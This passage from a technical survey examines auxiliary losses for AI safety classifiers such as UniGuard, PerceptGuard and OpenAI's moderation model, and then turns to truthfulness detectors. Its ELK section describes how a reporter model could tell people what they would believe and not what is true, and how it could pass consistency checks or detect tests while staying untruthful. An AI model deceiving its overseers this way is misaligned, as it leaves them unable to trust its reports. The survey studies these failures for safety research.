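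This check removes explanations that depend on the wording of the question, but it would not catch a word that GPT-4o-mini always wrongly associates with harm. One human expert labelled 50 prompts from each dataset. Agreement with the synthetic labels was moderate, with Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) between 0.44 and 0.55. Many of the disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

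The total loss is

L = L_prompt/(2σ₁²) + L_words/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

where training also adjusts σ₁ and σ₂, giving less weight to the task with the larger loss. Within each task, LEG multiplies the cross-entropy by

1 + δ·(1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability of the correct label and γ controls how quickly the extra weight fades as p rises. For a token, δ measures how one-sided its use is in the training data. If it is unsafe in 90 cases out of 100, δ is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 when the token is unsafe in the current prompt and zero when it is safe. The prompt-level δ combines these counts. A mistake on "kill" in a question about killing a person therefore costs more than the same mistake in a question about killing a computer process. This seems risky, because the harmless exceptions are the examples that would teach a classifier not to rely on keywords.

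Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with a classifier that used the same encoder but learned only the prompt label. The table gives F1, averaged over three seeds, on datasets that the models had not trained on. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a chatbot.

| Trained on | Tested on | Label only, 86M | LEG, 86M | Label only, 304M | LEG, 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 74.96 | 75.56 | 76.71 | 79.04 |
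| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 57.14 | 67.59 | 61.24 | 69.98 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.11 | 82.07 | 81.45 | 81.59 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 57.86 | 55.30 | 59.30 | 61.67 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 72.78 | 78.55 | 75.83 | 78.03 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 65.08 | 66.70 | 66.30 | 67.52 |

LEG did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 12 was 2.8 points. On familiar data, it did better in three of six comparisons. Both guards learned from the same prompts, so extra text cannot explain the difference.

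The δ terms could explain part of it, since the label-only guard did not have them. The paper's ablation removes these terms but keeps the word task. Its scores are on average 1.7 points higher than the label-only scores, with six higher and six lower. Most of that average gain comes from guards trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat. The paper has no version with the δ terms but without the word task.

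Even the large ToxicChat gains may partly reflect the choice of classification threshold. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat prompts are unsafe, so a few extra false alarms can greatly reduce F1. When trained on this dataset, the 86M version of LEG had 89.5% recall but only 54.1% precision, and moving the threshold raised its F1 from about 67 to 75. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, would have shown whether the classifier ranked prompts better or only had a better-placed threshold.

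To test whether the marked words affected the verdict, Islam and Surdeanu masked them and ran the prompt classifier again. With the 304M version trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, masking the top word reduced F1 from 87.8 to 66.1, and masking three reduced it to 37.8. The verdict depended on these words, but a keyword detector would show the same pattern. Masking "hack" and "steal" can also make a request harmless, in which case the classifier should change its verdict.

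### Training-only explanations in PerceptGuard

PerceptGuard, a guard for requests that combine text, images, audio and video, learns to write explanations but doesn't need them to reach a verdict. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, built it from a 3-billion-parameter model and trained it with four equally weighted losses:

L = L_cls + L_rel + L_gen + L_intent

- L_cls is the cross-entropy on the safety labels, both for the complete request and for parts that have their own labels.
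- L_rel penalises inconsistent scores. If every part is harmless but the combination is harmful, for example, the combination should score at least 0.2 higher than any part.
- L_gen is the next-token loss on a written explanation and verdict.
- L_intent trains the model to recognise the type of attack, such as a jailbreak or a harmful event split into harmless-looking fragments.

The safety head uses the features at the end of the input, before any explanation begins, so L_gen and L_intent can affect its classification only through the weights it shares with the rest of the model.

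Jiang and colleagues proved a condition under which this helps, extending the gradient-alignment condition to steps of finite size. Let g be the gradient of L_cls, a the gradient of the auxiliary loss and d the update without that loss. Let β limit how quickly g can change as the weights move. If q = g·a is positive, adding λa to the update gives a lower classification loss after the step, provided that the step size η satisfies

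η < 2q / [β‖a‖·(‖d‖ + ‖d + λa‖)]

For example, take the loss w²/2 at w = 1, with d, a, λ and β all equal to 1. The limit on η is 2/3. With η = 0.5, the ordinary step reaches w = 0.5 and the step with the auxiliary gradient reaches the minimum at zero. With η = 0.8, the ordinary step reaches 0.2, while the step with the auxiliary gradient overshoots to −0.6 and ends with a higher loss. Like the simpler condition, the proposition covers only one step and the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee a benefit on new data.

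The ablation adds the losses one at a time. All versions output a verdict without writing an explanation. Multi2AV-Safety, the researchers' own benchmark, contains 11,024 harmful requests.

| Losses | Request F1 | Response F1 | Recall on Multi2AV-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_cls | 87.44 | 74.05 | 71.43 |
| L_cls + L_rel | 88.60 | 73.39 | 76.24 |
| L_cls + L_rel + L_gen | 89.01 | 72.56 | 82.18 |
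| All four | 88.98 | 74.83 | 86.06 |

Adding the explanation loss raised recall by 5.9 points, and adding the intent loss raised it by another 3.9. A guard can raise recall by flagging more requests, but request F1, which also covers harmless requests, stayed about the same. The full version wrongly flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless multimodal requests, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni, which writes out its reasoning.

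It is less clear whether the explanations caused the gain from L_gen. That loss includes the written verdict, so it trains the shared weights on the safety label a second time. Training on the written verdict alone, or on shuffled explanations, would separate the effect of this repeated label from that of the explanations. The explanation loss also lowered response F1 by 0.8 points, but adding the intent loss more than offset the drop.

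Multi2AV-Safety also overlaps with the guard's training data. Both use the same attack types and share at least two published attack methods, although the researchers kept individual examples, scenarios and exact templates separate. The gain from L_intent was largest on adversarial attacks, at 13.2 points, but it may be smaller for attacks that fit none of the training categories.

### Guard models that reason before answering

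Some guard models write an explanation before every verdict. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one on 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps, then used preference training on difficult cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks it, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

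OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer only if it was right for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from. Both models reason, so the difference reflects the extra training. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that the written reasoning can contain hallucinations, including rules that are not in the policy.

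Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) make the clearest comparison in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data with and without reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. One version learned both modes, reasoning on half the examples and answering directly on the rest, so the effect of training on reasoning can be separated from the effect of writing it out at test time. The table gives average F1 on standard safety benchmarks and on two benchmarks with custom policies, such as a ban on tax advice.

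| Training | Mode at test time | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Direct | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Both modes | Direct | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both modes | Reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Reasoning only | Reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasoning only | Reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |

On the standard benchmarks, the guard trained in both modes did equally well whether or not it wrote out its reasoning, and it did better than the guard trained only on labels. Explanations therefore seem to have helped as a training target, even with the full training set. However, the differences are small, and the published error estimates cover only variation between repeated answers, not between training runs.

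Reasoning at test time was more useful for custom policies. Most of the improvement came from a benchmark whose policies can contradict the training rules, such as by allowing slurs in a game. A guard then has to apply the new policy instead of the definition of harm it learned in training, and writing out the steps may help. Longer reasoning (about 300 tokens on average) also helped on these policies, although one sentence (about 15 tokens on average) was enough on the standard benchmarks.

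Liu, Li and colleagues started from GuardReasoner's weights and continued training with labels alone or with written reasoning. At 8 billion parameters, average F1 was 83.0 with labels alone and 83.6 with reasoning. At 3 billion, it was 83.0 with labels alone and 82.8 with reasoning. The label-only versions had already learned from explanations, so these results mainly suggest that writing explanations at test time adds little on standard benchmarks.

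Written reasoning also takes much longer. In the same paper's tests, GuardReasoner 8B took 792 milliseconds per input, while Qwen3Guard 8B, which answers directly, took 64. Qwen3Guard 8B also had a slightly higher average F1 under the better of two ways of mapping its labels, though it was trained on different data. Timings are comparable only within a paper because they vary greatly with the setup. For example, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, measured 4,408 milliseconds for GuardReasoner 8B.

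Latent reasoning is a compromise between writing out an explanation and answering directly. The guard feeds its internal state back in as the next input for a few steps, without producing words. Training starts with written explanations and gradually replaces them with these steps. The 8B guard built by Sai and colleagues matched GuardReasoner's F1 of 83.8 in 342 milliseconds. Skipping all six latent steps lowered its F1 to 80.9, but the guard had trained with those steps, so this doesn't measure how well it could have learned to answer directly. The 8B latent guard built by Liu, Li and colleagues reached 85.0 in 57 milliseconds.

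Latent guards can still produce explanations for human reviewers, but training them to do so is an auxiliary objective only if it changes the guard. In RealGuard, the explanation model's gradients stop before they reach the guard, so they cannot affect its verdicts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) instead trains the latent states both to predict safety and to reconstruct a teacher model's written reasoning. The resulting guard outperformed the teacher in most tests, including out-of-distribution ones, and ran 19.4 times faster.

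OpenAI limits how often its internal reasoning classifier runs by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to send it. In some cases it runs in the background, so users don't have to wait for its verdict, but OpenAI can still intervene if it finds unsafe content.

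## Losses that require the same answer across formats and sources

A request to leak customer records is equally harmful in a chat message and in an agent's log, but a classifier trained on chat messages may miss it in the log. Two kinds of auxiliary loss address this problem. Pairwise agreement penalises the classifier when its features or scores differ across versions of the same case. Distribution matching compares whole collections of text, such as public datasets and a company's own traffic, and penalises features that reveal which collection a text came from.

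A perfect classifier can satisfy pairwise agreement, because two versions of a case with the same label should get the same score. Distribution matching, however, can conflict with accuracy. If one collection contains far more harmful text than the other, an accurate classifier's features must be distributed differently in the two collections.

### Pairwise agreement in UniGuard

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) applied pairwise agreement to Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard with 600 million parameters. Before this training, the guard did well on prompts and responses but had an F1 of only 9.8 on ATBench, a benchmark of long agent logs.

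They first chose 1,000 cases, some clear and some difficult, from four public safety datasets. The datasets already contained a prompt for each case and a response for about half. A language model then wrote versions in three more formats: a conversation with several turns, the log of one agent using tools, and the log of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 texts, of which 71% were agent logs.

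The guard's encoder turns a text into a weighted average of its token features. A linear head uses this average to predict safe or unsafe. During training, a second head turns the same average into an embedding, z, which is a list of 256 numbers scaled to length 1. The total loss is

L = L_cls + α·L_ctr + L_cal, with α = 0.3

L_cls is the usual cross-entropy on the safety label. L_ctr is a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes other embeddings apart. Two texts match if they come from the same case and have the same label. For a text i with one matching text j in the training batch, the loss is

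−log [exp(z_i·z_j/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a/τ)]

where the sum covers every other text in the batch and the temperature τ is 0.07. Each batch contains 16 pairs, so a text usually has one match and 30 non-matches. If its similarity to all 31 is 0.5, the loss is ln 31 ≈ 3.43. If its similarity to the match rises to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.35.

The non-matches include texts with the same label, so the loss also pushes apart two unsafe texts about different cases. This loss trains the encoder to recognise a case in any format, while L_cls trains it to recognise harm.

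L_cal is a calibration loss, which penalises confidence that is out of line with the guard's reliability on the same case. Let c be the probability that the guard gives to its predicted label for one text, and let r be the average probability that it gives to the correct label for the matching texts. The loss for that text is

0.2·max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1·max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% when the same case appears as a conversation. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Swapping the two probabilities would halve it. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence more because a person or a stronger model can review uncertain cases, while a confident mistake goes through without review.

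With r held fixed, the gradient of this penalty with respect to c never exceeds 0.38, while the cross-entropy gradient on a correctly classified text is at least 1 in the opposite direction. The calibration loss can therefore slow the rise in confidence on such a text but cannot reverse it.

### Separating the effects of the data and the losses

Pham and colleagues tested the guard on ATBench and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy with each case. PolicyGuardBench contains agent logs, and DynaBench contains interactions with custom rules. The table gives F1 for each benchmark, then average F1 and ECE across all three. Lower ECE is better.

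| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| With contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| With calibration loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| With both | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the data. Fine-tuning on the new texts with only the classification loss raised average F1 by 32.1 points, though this version also had a new classification head. Adding the contrastive loss, with the same texts and labels, raised F1 by another 13.5 points, so that part of the gain did not come from extra text.

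The paper reports a larger effect for the contrastive loss, 20.5 points, measured by removing it from the full version. But the version without it still includes the calibration loss, which on its own lowered F1 by 7.5 points. The 20.5 points therefore include the effect of offsetting this damage as well as the contrastive loss's own benefit.

Pham and colleagues don't explain why the calibration loss hurt. One possibility is that, without the contrastive loss, the guard's scores for matching texts differ more often, so the penalty limits its confidence on more examples. Most of the drop was on PolicyGuardBench.

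The paper reports one score per version and no repeated runs with different random seeds. The contrastive loss improved F1 by at least nine points on every benchmark, which is unlikely to be noise. Noise could easily explain the half-point difference between the last version and the one with only the contrastive loss. The damage from the calibration loss is harder to judge, because a large drop from such a mild penalty is surprising.

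The calibration loss did make the guard's confidence more useful. The researchers set a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of the development cases itself and refer the rest for review. On the three benchmarks, the guard trained with both losses decided 73% to 78% of cases. Without the calibration loss, it decided only 34% to 42%, although its F1 on those cases was higher.

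A developer could get most of this calibration improvement without the extra loss. Thermometer, an existing method, trains a separate small model to adjust the guard's probabilities afterwards. It reached an average ECE of 10.2, compared with 7.9 for the calibration loss, and F1 stayed about the same.

The form of the agreement loss also mattered little. Penalising differences between the predictions for matching texts, instead of between their embeddings, gave an average F1 of 68.4. A triplet loss, which requires each text to be closer to a matching text than to a non-matching one, gave 69.1. But a loss that pulled all safe texts towards one point and all unsafe texts towards another gave only 49.6. Pham and colleagues suggest that this loss is too coarse because unsafe texts can involve very different kinds of harm.

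The benchmarks' "unseen formats" were partly familiar from training. The training data included logs in the styles of three common agent frameworks, so ATBench tested whether a guard could handle a new log format, not whether it could handle agent logs without having trained on any. Removing the single-agent logs, almost half of the training texts, lowered average F1 from 68.7 to 65.5, but that version still trained on the multi-agent logs, and no version excluded both kinds.

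### Varying the policy

Guards that receive a written policy can learn to ignore it if every training example comes with the same list of forbidden categories, because the list then carries no information about the label. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) address this in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* by varying the policy during training. Their first method, category deletion, removes one to five categories at random but always leaves at least one that a harmful message violates. The second, guideline editing, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the policy so that it forbids a message it used to allow, which changes the label from safe to unsafe.

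UniGuard learns to give the same answer when a change in format doesn't change the harm. Policy variation instead trains a guard to change its answer to the same message when the rules change. It does this only through the data and labels, with no extra loss term, so it is an alternative to an auxiliary objective.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on AEGIS2.0 data and tested it on FinancialRisk, a benchmark whose rules for financial services were absent from training.

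| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policies | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Original policies, examples duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The duplicated examples matched the size of the full augmented dataset, so the gain did not come from training on more examples. Some of the gain may come from a lower effective threshold, because recall rose while precision fell.

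The benefit also depended on the starting model. Gemma 2 2B had an F1 of 0.81 on FinancialRisk before safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 0.75, and policy variation raised it to 0.80. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests with some unfamiliar categories, policy variation lowered Gemma's recall from 0.64 to 0.57.

Guideline editing alone produced a guard that flagged everything, because the edits only changed labels from safe to unsafe. That guard still had an F1 of 0.67, which is a reason for caution about UniGuard's F1 of 0.664 on ATBench, since Pham and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately.

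### Domain-adversarial training

Distribution matching is useful when a developer has plenty of text from deployment but no labels or matched versions. OpenAI was in this position when it began building its moderation classifier. Labelled public datasets mostly contained short texts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while OpenAI's traffic contained much longer texts, often with worked examples for the model to imitate.

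Markov and colleagues used domain-adversarial training. The extra head that learns to tell the sources apart, called a critic, turns each text's features into a number. Its loss is the gap between the average number for public text and the average for production text:

L_d = |mean_public f_d(features) − mean_production f_d(features)|

The whole system then solves a minimax problem:

min over encoder and main heads of [L_main + λ · max over critic of L_d], with λ = 0.01

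Training updates the critic's weights to widen the gap, and the encoder's weights to narrow it and keep the main loss low. Scaling up the critic's output would be enough to widen the gap, so training keeps each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01. With this limit, the largest gap approximates a scaled version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other.

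An older method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), uses an ordinary classifier to predict the source. When that classifier easily tells the sources apart, the encoder gets almost no gradient from it. Markov and colleagues found the Wasserstein version more stable.

They tested it with three sets of labelled data and added 100,000 unlabelled production texts for the adversarial versions. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic, averaged over the eight harm categories. Each category's score is the mean of three runs.

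| Labelled training data | Main loss only | With adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| The same plus 60,000 production examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The adversarial loss helped most when there was no labelled production data. With public data alone, it improved the score in every category, raising self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. Labelling 60,000 production examples helped far more than the adversarial loss. Once those labels were available, adding the loss slightly lowered the scores for sexual content, hate and violence, and most of the remaining average gain came from one rare category, graphic violence.

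The adversarial loss also interfered with the synthetic examples that OpenAI had written partly to correct errors on hateful content. Adding these examples improved the hate score when training didn't use the adversarial loss, but lowered it from 0.491 to 0.476 when it did.

The main-loss versions never used the 100,000 unlabelled texts, so this experiment does not separate the effect of matching from the effect of seeing production text. A useful control would train on the same texts with a next-token loss.

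### The base-rate objection

Matching the feature distributions of two sources can make a classifier worse if harmful text is more common in one source than in the other. Suppose a company trains on data from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its safeguards), and half of that data is harmful, but only 1% of its production traffic is. If the features have the same distribution in both sources, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of each.

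A classifier's error rate is at least the difference between the share of texts it flags and the share that is harmful. If it flags the same share q of both sources, its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| on the red-team data, where half the texts are harmful, and at least |q − 0.01| on production traffic, where 1% are. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.49 for any q. A classifier that makes no errors on the red-team data flags half of production traffic, almost all of it wrongly, while one that flags only 1% of production traffic misses at least 98% of the harmful red-team texts.

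Base rates often differ greatly in practice. Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of randomly chosen production texts, but in about 40% of the texts their selection method picked for labelling.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). Their lower bound on the sum of the errors depends on how much the label distributions differ and how closely the features match. It is looser than the direct calculation, giving only about 0.14 for rates of 50% and 1%, but it shows that the problem can arise even when the features match imperfectly.

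The direct argument also extends to partial matching. If the shares that a classifier flags in the two sources differ by at most t, its error rates on the two sources must sum to at least 0.49 − t. A weak adversarial loss may leave t too large for the bound to matter, so the objection does not show that OpenAI's classifier had this problem. It does show that increasing λ until the critic fails completely is a bad idea when base rates differ.

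Equal base rates don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single feature. In the training source, the feature's values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and texts with values above −0.5 are harmful. In the target source, the values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and texts with values below 1.5 are harmful. Half the texts in each source are harmful, and a classifier that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either.

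Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to the training values and subtracts 1 from the target values. Both sources are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions are identical. But the harmful texts are in the upper half for one source and the lower half for the other. Every classifier is therefore wrong about each value in exactly one source, so its error rates on the two sources sum to 1.

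Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between datasets of handwritten and photographed digits, which contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target dataset rose rapidly for fewer than ten training iterations and then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the source dataset kept rising. A developer without labelled target data would not see the decline.

### Removing a concept with an adversary

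Developers can use the same adversarial method to remove a known shortcut. Instead of the source, the critic predicts a concept that should not affect the verdict, such as the writer's gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this method can fail because a critic's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the concept remains.

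Suppose the label and the concept agree in 80% of the training examples. Even if the encoder removes the concept completely, a critic can still use the core features to predict the label, and so predict the concept with 80% accuracy. The critic can therefore reach 80% accuracy whether or not the features still contain some of the concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that adversarial training can favour features that still contain part of the concept it is meant to remove. They analysed a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, with one head for the main label and one adversarial head for the concept. Under their assumptions, some layer that keeps part of the concept gives the adversarial head the same accuracy as a clean layer would. It also gives the main classifier a larger margin, which is the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. With further assumptions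 about the hardest examples, this contaminated layer also has a lower combined loss than the clean one.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to detect contradictions between sentences. The unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". They measured the classifier's dependence on this concept by its accuracy on examples where the usual correlation between label and concept fails. If a clean classifier gets 80% of these right and the trained one gets 60%, the dependence score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

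Adversarial training lowered this score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were the tweet author's gender and race, it made no significant difference. Another test started with a contradiction detector that barely used negation words. After several rounds of adversarial training, the detector relied on them more.

An adversarial loss can therefore introduce the shortcut it was meant to remove. Null-space projection, a related method, damaged core features more directly. It also relies on a probe, but it edits the features after training, so it is not an auxiliary loss. It trains a linear probe to predict the concept, deletes the direction in feature space that the probe uses, and repeats. Because the label and the concept are correlated, that direction includes part of the core features, so each deletion can remove some of them. When the researchers applied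 the method to clean contradiction detectors, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation they tested above zero.

### Matching within each label

One reply to the base-rate objection is to match the features of harmful texts across the two sources, and separately those of harmless texts. The classifier can then flag a different share of each source. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, proved that if this matching is perfect, the classifier's error rates on the two sources sum to at most twice its highest error rate on any one label in the training source. For example, if it misses 5% of harmful training texts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the sum is at most 10%.

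Features can't be matched within each label directly because the target data have no labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the training examples to imitate the target's base rate, then match the distributions. If 50% of the training examples and 1% of the target examples are harmful, each harmful training example gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each harmless one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Matching the reweighted distributions also matches the features within each label if the features separate the labels cleanly.

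The target's base rate is also unknown, but we can estimate it from the classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts in the training source and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a share π of production traffic is harmful and the same rates apply there, it flags 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) of that traffic. If it flags 5.85%, π must be 1%.

When harm is rare, this estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. If the rate on production traffic is really 6%, the classifier flags 6.84% of the traffic and the estimate rises to 2.2%, more than twice the true figure. Safety classifiers often face both rare harm and uncertain false-positive rates.

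The evidence for the method comes from image recognition. On 100 digit-recognition tasks with different mixtures of digits, reweighting improved on DANN every time, by an average of 6.6 points. On four standard image benchmarks, it gained 1.2 to 2.7 points. When Tachet des Combes and colleagues made the label distributions differ more by discarding 70% of the training images from half of the classes, the gains grew to between 5.6 and 9.3 points. That shift is still much smaller than one from 50% to 1%.

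Results on text are less encouraging. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 alternatives to ordinary training on data whose source was correlated with the label. For hate speech, it combined two datasets so that 20% of the training texts from one source and 80% from the other were hateful, then reversed these proportions at test time. Matching the sources without regard to the label would reduce accuracy here even on the training data, because perfect matching would force the error rates on the two sources to sum to at least 0.6.

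The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group in the reversed test, averaged over five seeds. The other two tasks use clinical notes to detect drug abuse and to predict whether a patient will die. MMD matches distributions by comparing their statistics without a critic. Downsampling discards training examples until the source no longer predicts the label.

| Method | Hate speech | Drug abuse | Mortality |
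|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| DANN | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| DANN, conditional on the label | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| MMD | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

Tan and colleagues show mathematically that predictions should be independent of the source within each label when the source affects both the wording and the share of positive labels. Yet the conditional version of DANN, which is designed to produce this independence, did worse than ordinary training on hate speech. The theory applies to the finished classifier, and adversarial training may not produce one that meets the condition. Downsampling, which removes the correlation between source and label from the data, did best or tied for best on all three tasks.

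Downsampling needs labelled examples of every combination of source and label, whereas OpenAI's method needed only unlabelled production text. Downsampling also discards much of the data when there are many sources and some combinations are rare. A developer with enough labels should still try it first, perhaps along with curated examples that break the correlation between source and label.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma instead recommend creating pairs of texts that differ in the unwanted concept but keep the same meaning, then training the classifier to give both texts the same features. This is pairwise agreement, as in UniGuard. The base-rate objection does not apply, because the texts in each pair share a label and the method does not force the classifier to flag the same share of texts from two sources. But if a generated agent log omits the detail that made the original request harmful, the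 loss trains the classifier to ignore that detail. Pairs that cover only some forms of a shortcut may also leave the classifier relying on the others.

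## Extra objectives for detectors of falsehood and deception

People who label statements as true or false can only record what they believe. If they are right about every training example, a detector that has learned "true" and one that has learned "what the labeller would believe" have the same training loss. The two detectors differ only on statements the labeller would get wrong, which is where a detector would be most useful. Training for consistent answers across formats doesn't distinguish them, because rewriting a claim as an agent log doesn't change whether the labeller would believe it. The extra objective has to favour truth for a reason other than fit to the labels.

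### Penalties on how a detector reaches its answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem using an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A second head, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People label only scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

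Two different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly. The "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show an old picture, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports the diamond as safe.

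With perfect labels, the training loss doesn't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so even a lightly weighted penalty can determine which one is learned. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the examples, and these mistakes are predictable from the video. The human simulator can still reach a loss of zero. A direct translator that is 98% confident in every answer has an average cross-entropy of about 0.098, so to achieve a lower total loss, its penalty must be lower by more than 0.098/λ, where λ is the penalty's weight.

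The report, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers five penalties and gives a counterexample to each.

| Penalised property | Why it might rule out the human simulator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simulating a person takes a whole model of human reasoning, while translating takes only a dictionary of concepts | The dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows, but the model of human reasoning does not |
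| Computation time | Simulating a person takes a lot of reasoning, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | If the training questions need only easy reasoning, looking things up in a huge predictor can take longer |
| Use of late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can stop once the predictor has located the diamond | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
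| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can check that it has the expected predictor and answer nonsense otherwise |
| Inconsistency across scenarios | The simulator may report tampering in only one of two nearly identical cases | A reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks without being truthful |

In the third counterexample, a thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to see a safe diamond, but it is not yet clear whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, but it then gives the wrong answer if the theft happens.

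Combining penalties can close some of these gaps. A simulator that checks for the expected predictor has to store a description of that predictor, which a complexity penalty would discourage. But the description could be short even if the predictor is enormous, as with a physics simulation that has a few laws and a vast number of atoms.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

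ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough to reject a penalty. The counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought a computation penalty might still work if the dataset's questions required hard enough reasoning, and left this for future research.

### Contrast-consistent search

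*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which avoids the labeller's mistakes by using no labels. It trains a probe to follow the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For the question "Are cats mammals?", a language model reads the question once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". The two versions differ in truth, but also in their last word. To remove the second difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. The probe then estimates the probability that each version is true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Its loss for the pair is

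L = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises low confidence. If p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.4, the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. Both terms are necessary because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimise the consistency term alone, and one that always outputs 0 would minimise the confidence term alone.

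Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so minimizing the loss can separate the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy.

CCS uses these terms as its entire loss. A developer with some labels could instead add them to the usual cross-entropy loss as an auxiliary objective. Unlike adding a separate head, this would affect a probe trained on frozen activations.

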